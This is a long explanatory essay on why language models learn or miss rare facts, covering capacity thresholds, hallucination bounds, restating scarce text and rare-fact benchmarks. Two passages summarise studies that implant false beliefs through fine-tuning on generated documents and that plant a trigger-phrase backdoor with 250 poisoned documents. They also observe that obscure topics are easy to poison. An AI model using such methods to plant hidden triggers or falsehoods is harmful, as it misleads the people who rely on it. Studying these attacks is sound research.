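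The junk experiment fits this explanation, even though more exposures did help there. The junk consisted of random facts that rarely recurred, so it contained nothing worth storing and didn't compete for capacity for long. It mainly slowed learning. Web text contains patterns that a network can keep using to lower its loss, so the competition continues however long training lasts.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found a mechanism that may explain this effect of frequency during training. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Training on a few examples changed a small model's parameters to fit them, but updates from ordinary text undid much of that change before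 the next examples arrived. Larger models kept more of what they had learned, so later examples could build on it.

Huang and colleagues inserted either one example in every batch of training text or 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The average frequency was the same, but the models learned less when the examples came in widely spaced groups. A fact's average frequency may therefore overstate how likely a model is to keep it if most of its exposures come close together, as they might for a brief news story. This is an extrapolation from tasks with an underlying rule to arbitrary facts. In an extreme case of the same forgetting, later training on longitudes erased all knowledge of book authors.

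### Testing the exponent

To measure how the threshold changes with network size, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups and made some groups far more frequent than others. The biographies together made up 1% of the text. For each network size, they went down the groups from most to least frequent until recall fell below 80%, and took that group's frequency as the threshold.

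This gave the measured exponent of 1.152. The predicted exponent of 1.283 came from a separate measurement of how loss on the web text fell as networks grew. The match is good for a theory that uses no information about recall, but the difference matters over large changes in size. For a model 100 times larger, the threshold falls about 370-fold with the predicted exponent and 200-fold with the measured one.

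Gu and colleagues also looked for the relationship in released models, using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on Wikidata facts. They could not count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used the monthly views of the related Wikipedia page instead. For each model, they estimated the lowest popularity at which it correctly answered 60% of the questions about subjects at least that popular.

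In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this popularity threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, with a different exponent for each family. A single power law also fitted a wider set of 30 models fairly well and predicted the thresholds of another family, OLMo. These results support the general relationship but test the exponent only weakly, because page views may not be proportional to how often a fact appears in training. Individual models can also be far from the trend. Gu and colleagues used the trend to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

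Released models show no sudden jumps when researchers average over many facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictable Confabulations* that the accuracy of the scholarly references that models recall rises smoothly with model size and with the amount of literature on the topic. Individual facts could still have sharp thresholds, because a topic contains facts of many frequencies and models would pass their thresholds one after another as they grow. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in varied data for a similar reason.

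Frequency only partly explains which facts a model keeps, even for individual facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training on a real corpus by counting the passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Between two checkpoints, models forgot about 5% of the facts that had come up more than 1,000 times in that interval, and learned about 8% of those that had come up only one to ten times. Some of the rare facts may have been easy to guess. Lu and colleagues found that networks could sometimes give the longitude of a company they had never seen, for instance because its name included a region. Such facts follow partly from general rules, so a model needs to store fewer bits for them than the number of possible answers suggests.

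### Learning more facts from less data

If a collection of facts is just below the threshold, removing some of them can increase the number a network learns, because the remaining facts fill the same share of the text and each appears more often.

Gu and colleagues tried this with the network of 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, keeping the mixing ratio at 0.2. They measured recall over all 1.28 million people, including those they had removed:

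| Share of biographies kept | Recall over the full set |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

When trained on a quarter of the biographies, the network learned nearly all the facts in them. It learned the most facts with 56.25% of the biographies (720,000 people), but almost none with 62.5% (800,000 people).

Stating facts more briefly has the same effect, because more statements fit into the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues used the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies and ten paraphrases of each. They then added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%. When the added entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, each fact became about twice as frequent and the network learned four times as many birth dates.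 At 30%, each fact was about three times as frequent and the network learned 20 times as many. Leaving out half of the biographies instead also produced a fourfold gain. Recall rose much faster than frequency, as one would expect near a threshold.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites a later result by Ye and colleagues that also supports pruning data to make better use of limited capacity. However, a model cannot learn the facts that developers remove. Near the threshold this loss is small, since the model would have learned hardly any of them anyway, but a larger model might have learned them all.

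### Assumptions, and what they mean for truth

The derivation assumes an ideal learner, but real training falls short of that. An ideal learner would have ignored Allen-Zhu and Li's junk data, which contained almost nothing worth storing, but their networks lost most of their useful knowledge to it at 100 exposures. Real thresholds may therefore be higher than the formula suggests, and may depend on training details it omits.

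The theory also assumes that all the facts in a collection are equally frequent and independent of each other, which is why it predicts that a network will learn them together. If their frequencies differ, each fact still has to pass the threshold, but a growing network learns them gradually, starting with the most common.

Gu and colleagues also assume that the facts and the web text share no information. This is clearly wrong for well-known facts, which appear all over the web, but more reasonable for obscure ones. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly assumes that different kinds of text share a core of common knowledge but overlap little in their rare, specialised knowledge, and calls this a useful idealisation.

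The formula does not take into account whether a fact is true. Suppose a false date for some event appears 20 times as often as the correct one. With the exponents of 1.283 and 1.152, a model would need to be about 10 to 13 times larger for the correct date to be worth storing than for the false one. Models between those two sizes would store only the false date, and smaller models would store neither and have to guess.

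The true date could have an advantage that this calculation leaves out, because other passages may depend on it. Those passages would raise its effective frequency above the number of times it is explicitly stated. A false date gets this support only if other writers have relied on it.

But a network benefits from these connections only if it uses the stored date to work out the related facts, and Lu and colleagues found that small networks often don't. They trained networks on the longitudes of companies and on the differences in longitude between pairs of companies. The differences follow from the longitudes by subtraction, so they should have needed little extra space, but they were no easier to memorise than differences between companies whose longitudes were not in the data. Memorisation was also no easier when each fact was stated in both directions, from company to representative and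 from representative to company. Only closely matched attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, were easier to memorise together. These networks had only tens of millions of parameters and learned from isolated facts rather than ordinary prose, so larger language models may make better use of such connections. To the extent that they don't, a true fact, like a false one, has to pass the threshold mainly through the texts that state it directly.

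## What happens on topics with little text?

In the earlier example, a village's drainage rules appear in only three documents of a trillion-word training set. Suppose these documents give the deadline for landowners to clear their ditches, list who clears which ditch, and disagree about the fine for failing to. A model trained on this text can give false answers about the village for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

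### Exposures, contexts and sources

The clearing day is an arbitrary fact, and its three mentions in a trillion words are almost certainly below the threshold frequency. Repeating the same documents thousands of times would solve this problem.

Repeating the same documents would not help the model learn how the village assigns its ditches, because they cover too few different ditches. Suppose each ditch has two possible owners, and the village follows a rule that takes 200 bits to describe beyond what the model already knows about land and water. Listing the owners takes 1 bit per ditch, so the rule is shorter than the list only when the text covers more than 200 ditches. If the documents mention only 12, the list takes just 12 bits, and only text about other ditches can make the rule worth learning.

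The model lacks independent sources for the amount of the fine. Suppose there are two possible amounts and each writer independently gives the right one 70% of the time. With one document, the model has a 70% chance of learning from a correct one. With three, the majority is right 78% of the time, because the chance that all three writers are right is 0.7³ = 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. With 11 writers, the majority is right 92% of the time.

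| Independent sources | Majority right if each source is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each source is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |

When most writers share a misconception, adding writers makes the majority answer less likely to be right. If errors are random and can take many forms, three writers who are each right 70% of the time do better than the table shows. Their most common answer, with ties broken at random, is right about 85% of the time.

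These figures hold only if the writers are independent. If six of the 11 copied the amount from the same pamphlet, the pamphlet's amount is always the majority answer, so the accuracy falls back to 70%. On an obscure subject, there may be only one earlier account to copy from.

### Facts that appear only once

People also ask models about things that the training text never mentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that one can estimate how common such things are, and derives from that estimate a minimum rate of false statements for a model that predicts text well.

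Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 800 about well-known people who come up repeatedly and 200 about people who come up only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject appears nowhere in the remaining 999. A new statement from the same source is in much the same position as the one we removed, so about 20% of new statements will be about people the training set never mentions. The share of training examples that appear exactly once is called the singleton rate, and the idea of using it to estimate how much is missing goes back to Alan Turing.

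A calibrated model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur. About a fifth of the birthday statements that come up are ones the model has not seen, so about a fifth of those it writes should be unseen too. It can only guess these dates, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. About 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even if every statement in the training set was true.

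Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They proved that for arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model gets at least 18% of the answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that would get at most about 20.1% wrong in this case, so the minimum is close to what is achievable.

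With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 percentage points, and the formula gives no minimum. At a singleton rate of 20%, about 330,000 examples are needed for a minimum above zero. The theorem is therefore informative about large classes of facts, such as birthdays in general, but not about a small collection of facts from one village.

The proof assumes that correct answers are random and independent, that the training data contain no errors, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Errors in the data would probably raise the error rate further. Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a model that has only learned to predict text, because if it gave its favoured answers too much probability overall, scaling them down would reduce the loss. The original version of the argument needs an additional assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. *Innovation*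 (2026) notes that without this assumption, the minimum disappears once the training set is large enough.

In the theorem, the 200 birthdays mentioned once serve only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training data, so the minimum error rate would hold even for a model with unlimited memory that knew all 200. A real network will fail to store many of the facts it saw once, so its error rate should be higher than the minimum. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason why models invent references to scholarly articles, even though most such articles appear in training data more than once.

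In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved the false statements in some cases. It did so by making the model less calibrated, which is consistent with the theorem.

A model can also avoid the minimum by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly because people writing about a birthday rarely say that they don't know the date. The minimum therefore applies to models trained only to predict text, and later training can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage abstaining.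 Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right answer.

### Niche truths that follow from general rules

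The singleton argument applies only to facts that no rule predicts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as 572 < 120523. The training text may never compare these two numbers, but the rule for comparing numbers helps predict enough other text to be well worth the capacity it uses.

A model can predict some facts about the village just as easily without local documents, such as that the ditches carry water downhill or that a landowner who died in 1850 did not telephone the council. But no general rule gives the clearing day or the name of the person who dug the first ditch.

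Many facts are partly predictable. Knowledge of farming might narrow the clearing day to 30 days in autumn, which improves the odds of guessing it from 1 in 365 to 1 in 30 and reduces the missing information from 8.5 bits to 4.9. But the fact's frequency must still pass the same threshold before the model stores the remaining 4.9 bits.

General rules can also make a niche truth harder to learn. Suppose a pump makes the water in one ditch flow uphill. A model that relies on the rule that water flows downhill might give this a probability of 1 in 1,000, so recording it takes about 10 bits, whereas a model with no expectation would need 1. If few texts mention the pump, the model that relies on the rule will continue to answer that the water flows downhill. We should therefore expect errors on niche topics to lean towards what is typical elsewhere.

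### Teaching a model something false

If general rules protect niche truths, falsehoods that contradict those rules should be harder to teach than falsehoods that fit them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false claims. For each one, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents that treat the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3, a finished model with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

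Some of the claims concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others contradicted the record of a recent event, such as a golfer's decision about which tour to join. A third group were plausible technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

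The false claims were robust, except for some of the blatant ones. The trained models applied them in tasks that did not mention them, such as programming a smart oven after training on a false baking temperature. The models also kept most of the claims when instructed to reason from first principles and when another model argued against them in a four-turn debate. The false law of gravity was less stable. The model used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when prompted to find the errors in a text.

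A claim's initial plausibility, measured by the probability the original model gave to the false answer, explained around 60% of the variation in most of the measures. Models typically adopted the false claims after roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents continued to strengthen their belief in the blatant ones.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the difference inside a smaller model by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier could tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it failed on all the claims about events after the original training data and on three of the five about earlier events. As they point out, a detectable difference does not prove that the model treats a claim as false.

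These results support the idea that basic knowledge protects against falsehoods, but the protection is limited. The claim about Roman concrete conflicts with chemistry found in any large training set, yet the model mostly adopted falsehoods of this kind. Giving another model up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before each answer made hardly any difference. A general rule can exclude a niche falsehood only if the model applies the rule to that case. The experiment was also a severe test, because tens of thousands of added documents repeated the same falsehood and none contradicted it.

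A model can learn a behaviour from much less text when nothing in the rest of its training data competes with it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase is followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

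The trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so adding clean text provided no examples of anything else following it. With a contested fact, each document that states the truth makes the false answer less likely. If 10,000 documents give the correct date of a battle, 250 documents with a wrong date make up only 2.4% of the mentions. If three documents give the correct date of an event in an obscure village's history, 250 with a wrong date make up 98.8%. The village is therefore closer to the trigger, since little clean text competes with the false documents. The figure of 250 may not apply to facts, however, because producing gibberish is a single behaviour, while learning a false fact means storing a specific answer.

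### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could make up for a lack of sources by giving more weight to the reliable ones. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, equally likely at first. A source that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its answer. Three independent sources that agree, each right 70% of the time, give about 13 to 1, and four give about 30 to 1. The more reliable source should therefore outweigh three of the others but not four. A model could use topics with plenty of text to learn how reliable each source is, then apply this to topics with little.

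Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training produces this effect. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the aliases. Separate statements linked each alias to a person. Each began with one of two random strings representing different sources. One source's statements always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did.

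In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on statements from both sources about new aliases, without any questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement came from the reliable source. Nothing in the second stage rewarded treating the sources differently, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from each.

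The effect was small, became noticeable only at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable source was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, in one test, statements from a third source that the model had never encountered did better than those from the reliable source. They tested only artificial data, and they warn that a model might learn to rely on misinformation that is widespread and consistent enough to look reliable.

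Slocum and colleagues found no such effect in more realistic documents. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the false claims to well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. But all of their documents agreed with each other, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when sources conflict.

Models also have trouble with source reliability when the sources are in the prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model could fully keep an untrustworthy source from influencing its summaries, even when instructed to ignore it. A single rating for each source may be too crude in any case, since a newspaper with an excellent record on national politics may still be careless about ditches. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses results from the Learn2Discern benchmark showing that a source's credibility depends on the claim.

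### Restating scarce text

Developers can increase the frequency of scarce facts by having a language model restate the documents that contain them. Gu and colleagues did this with very short entries, but other methods generate far more text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and generated 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount. Their method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document and then describe how pairs and triples of them relate.

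After training on this text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, up from 39.5%. The original model reached 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant passages. Training on the original documents alone lowered the model's accuracy, and training on repeated rephrasings of them raised it much less for the same amount of text.

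EntiGraph adds no information about the world, but it can make explicit what the documents only imply. If one passage connects a landowner to a mill and another connects the mill to a ditch, the new text may connect the landowner to the ditch. The method provides more exposures to what is in the documents, and some new contexts. In a mathematical model of the process, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy levels off once the text covers everything that follows from the source.

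Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model propose its own ways of studying each document, such as making a timeline, testing itself or drawing an analogy. They compared this with simpler methods on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and on questions about companies' financial reports, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
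| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repeating the documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No extra training, documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

The number of exposures does not explain the whole difference. The generated questions and answers contained the tested facts at least as often as the Active Reading text, but the model learned less from them. Lin and colleagues think this is because the Active Reading text was more varied.

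Recall fell when restatements of 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles were added. Raising the learning rate and mixing in more ordinary text restored it, even though the tested articles' share of training fell from 80% to 2.5%. This is compatible with frequency being important, because those articles make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. A 2.5% share is still very large for them and probably well above the threshold.

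Lin and colleagues then restated all six million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens together with ordinary text. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. On two tests of better-known facts, the 8-billion-parameter model gained only two to four percentage points.

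These experiments measure agreement with the source, not truth. The collection Yang and colleagues used includes science fiction, where the correct answer is whatever the story says. Restating a document repeats its errors as much as its true statements. The language model that does the restating can also introduce new errors, which Yang and colleagues tried to limit by giving it the source document each time.

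Restatement can also give a false claim the supporting text it would otherwise lack. If a method generates text about how things are connected, it will also generate the consequences of a wrong date. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents about a false claim at 40,000 but made them more varied. The models answered direct questions about the claim much as before, but applied it far more often to related questions.

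Restatement also doesn't create independent sources, and it can cancel the benefit of having several. The majority of the three documents about the village's fine is right 78% of the time. If a developer restates only one of them 350 times, its version becomes the majority, and accuracy falls to 70%. Restating all three equally often keeps accuracy at 78%. Restating only the most reliable one could raise accuracy above 78%, but with three documents on a topic, there may be no way to tell which one that is.

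## How do the conditions move as models and training sets grow?

Adding parameters lowers the threshold frequency, so a network can keep rarer facts, but it doesn't add contexts for a rule, mentions of a fact or independent sources. A network ten times as large still has only three documents about the village's ditches to learn from. Adding text can supply more contexts, mentions and sources, but a network of fixed size then has to divide the same capacity among more facts and rules. Developers usually increase model size and training text together, so one can seldom tell from a released model which of the two produced a gain.

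### Sentence forms first, then facts by frequency

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, study the growth of both models and training sets with one mathematical model of text. Every sentence in this text model states a piece of knowledge in some grammatical form. The complexity of these forms, which they call syntax, stays the same as the amount of text grows, while the amount of knowledge keeps increasing.

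They base the growth of knowledge on two regularities in word use. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r^z, so a few words make up much of any text and most words are rare. Under Heaps' law, a text of N words contains about N^g different words, with g between 0.4 and 0.7, so new words keep appearing, but less and less often.

Pan and colleagues generate facts with a random process that follows both laws. Suppose a text so far contains n statements of F different facts. The next statement introduces a new fact with probability

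(β + gF) / (n + β)

where β is a constant. Otherwise it repeats an old fact, and the facts that have come up most often are the likeliest to come up again. With g = 0.5 and β = 1, a text of 100 statements contains about 20 different facts, so the next statement has an 11% chance of being new. After 10,000 statements there are about 220 different facts, and the chance has fallen to 1.1%.

For a learner that makes the best possible use of N sentences, Pan and colleagues prove that the average loss above the unavoidable minimum is at most of the order of

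A / N^(1−g) + B / N

The first term comes from knowledge and the second from syntax. The formula omits logarithmic factors. With g = 0.5, a hundred times as much text reduces the syntax term a hundredfold but the knowledge term only tenfold. In the experiments, the loss first fell for facts of every frequency, as the networks learned what the sentences look like. It then fell for the common facts, and only later for the rarer ones.

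To study growth in parameters, they consider a learner that knows exactly how the text is generated but can store only C bits. If all facts take up about the same space, the learner does best by storing the most common facts first until it runs out of space. The number of facts it stores is proportional to C. The frequency of the rarest stored fact is proportional to C^(−z), and the total loss from the facts it leaves out is proportional to C^(1−z).

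Pan and colleagues estimate that z is between 1.35 and 1.5 for knowledge in real text, based on networks trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. A model with ten times the capacity could then store ten times as many facts, and the rarest would be 22 to 32 times less frequent than the rarest fact the smaller model could store. Gu and colleagues' power law for the threshold frequency gives a factor of 14 to 19. The two ranges agree reasonably well, given that the estimate of z comes from an indirect comparison with artificial data.

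Pan and colleagues assume that a network soon finishes learning syntax, after which only facts compete for space. The theory of Gu and colleagues, in which other material keeps competing with facts, is more realistic because ordinary text contains more than grammar and facts, including arguments and computer code.

The experiments nevertheless show the predicted cutoff. Pan and colleagues trained networks on biographies of invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat as the networks grew and then dropped sharply at a critical size, much like the jumps in recall that Gu and colleagues observed. The networks trained on FineWeb-Edu also had a cutoff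 on PopQA, which was lower in larger networks, although popularity was again only a proxy for frequency.

### Why the tail never empties

In this model g = 1/z, so if z is between 1.35 and 1.5, g is between 0.67 and 0.74. Ten times as much text then contains about five times as many different facts. The old facts come up about ten times as often, but most of the new ones come up only once or twice.

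In the random process above, the share of different facts that appear exactly once settles near g. With g = 0.7, about 70% of the different facts in a very large text would appear only once, even if the text grew a thousandfold. Only about one in 380 would appear 1,000 times or more.

These rare facts do make up a smaller share of the text as it grows. The proportion of statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the text falls as N^(g−1), halving with each tenfold increase in text. The minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derived from this proportion, the singleton rate, would fall equally slowly.

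When the network and its training set both grow tenfold, a fact with a given frequency appears ten times as often. But with the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, the threshold frequency falls 14-fold, so a fact at the new threshold has about 30% fewer exposures than a fact at the old threshold had before the growth. If models and training sets keep growing in proportion, too few exposures should gradually replace too little capacity as the main obstacle. This could take a long time, and Huang and colleagues' larger models also retained more from each example.

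More text has a more lasting effect on general rules, because a rule takes the same number of bits however many contexts it covers. A 50,000-bit rule that needs 5,000 contexts to save as many bits as it takes up is not worth learning for a topic with 1,200. If contexts increase at the same rate as facts, ten times as much text would give that topic about 6,000, which is enough. The extra text helps with the village's rule for assigning ditches only if some of it is about the village.

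A false rule also appears in more contexts as the training set grows. In the earlier example where the popular answer follows a false rule 90% of the time, the false rule became worth storing at 5,900 contexts and the true one only at 50,000. At this rate of growth, going from 5,900 contexts to 50,000 takes about 20 times as much text. A larger training set can therefore make a shared misconception worth learning long before it makes the truth worth adding. Larger networks can also delay the switch from a stored list to any rule, because spare capacity makes the list easier to keep.

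### Larger models and popular errors

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million.

The threshold calculation suggests a partial explanation. Models in a certain range of sizes would store a popular false answer but not the rarer true one. Smaller models would store neither and may say something vague or irrelevant, which the test did not count as false. If this is right, truthfulness should fall as models grow and then rise again, although a model that stores the true answer may still not give it.

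The downward trend did not hold for later models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion but was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 43.6% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without examples in the prompt, while Gopher scored 29.5%, so more text had helped more than additional parameters. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the test before training on human feedback, which improved it greatly. The original result therefore describes models of a certain size and training, and is no longer good evidence that growth alone makes models less truthful.

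### Relevant documents and rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference in accuracy.

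Within the BLOOM family, accuracy on rare questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and concluded that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer rare questions well. Later work supports the logarithmic trend and the link between accuracy and the number of relevant documents, but gives reason to doubt the extrapolation.

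The largest test of the trend is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which Bojie Li put 1,400 questions to 201 models in 2026. The questions cover facts that one cannot work out, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted them into seven tiers using six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the first tier whose reference model could answer it, or into the seventh if none could. An automatic check then removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer.

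Li fitted a line to the 93 models with published weights and known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation. The line is the average of seven S-shaped curves. Models with half a billion parameters already get many of the first-tier facts right, while accuracy on the fourth tier rises most steeply and is still rising among the largest open models.

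The S-shape explains why extrapolating from rare questions can go wrong. On the sixth tier, the open models gained only 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size, and the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 16.5% without extra reasoning. If that trend continued in a straight line, reaching 67% would take a model about four million times larger. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and although OpenAI has not published its size, it cannot be anywhere near that large. Better training text may account for some of the gain. The S-shape may also account for some of it, because a straight line drawn from the curve's slow start overestimates the size needed for higher scores. Even so, the best models answered only 22% to 28% of the seventh tier correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

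The number of documents about a subject is also too crude a measure of exposure, because more text helps only with the facts it states. People mention a famous bridge when writing about traffic, weather and tourism, but few of those passages give its opening year. For the best-known subjects in Li's sample, models recognised the name in 73% of cases but knew the founding year in only 47%. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models knew the founding years of journals more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns less often.

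### Do newer models of the same size know more?

The Densing Law, a popular estimate, holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months, which would make each parameter about 11 times as effective after a year. Li tested whether this applies to rare facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For models of the same size, accuracy on these facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), compared with the 1.29 points a month that the Densing Law would have predicted.

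The interval is consistent with some progress. Its upper end is about four points a year, which is the gain a 1.8-fold increase in parameters would bring. The central estimate corresponds to a 1.3-fold increase, and both increases are far below 11-fold.

Li made the same comparison with scores that developers had published on other tests:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at equal size, in percentage points |
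| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects, with more reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.03 |

The gains are largest on tasks that depend most on reasoning. Some may come from test questions that leaked into the training data, but other evidence supports the same pattern. Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, came within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion on a general index of ability. A better training method can make a general procedure more compact or easier to learn, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to store a fact such as a founding year.

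In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found serious faults in the first version of Li's study. Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and more than 9% of the questions appeared to be ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of the leading closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of such models, and later revised the scoring and the questions. The finding that there was no trend over time held in every check Sturb and LawrenceC made, including comparisons within the same developer and with different scoring rules.

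Refusals could have hidden some progress, because the revised scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The extra refusals probably explain at least part of the gap. But the first version of the study also found no improvement over time, even though it penalised wrong answers, which favours cautious models.

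The flat trend also does not show that models of a given size have reached a hard limit. Lin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model overtook a much larger one on SimpleQA once restatements of Wikipedia had made the tested facts far more frequent in its training data. The trend describes how many rare facts a model of a given size learns from the mixtures of text that developers ordinarily use, and that number has changed little since 2023.

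### Knowing a fact and guessing it

When a model lacks a fact, it can decline to answer or make something up, and growth in knowledge does not determine which it does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and this behavior separately. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

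Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or with a refusal, so it measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer. A net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and does not penalise refusals.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives false answers to 1.6% of all questions and has a net score of about 58. The second has a rate of 59%, so it gives false answers to 23.6% and has a net score of about 36. The second model gives nearly 15 times as many false answers as the first, despite having the same accuracy.

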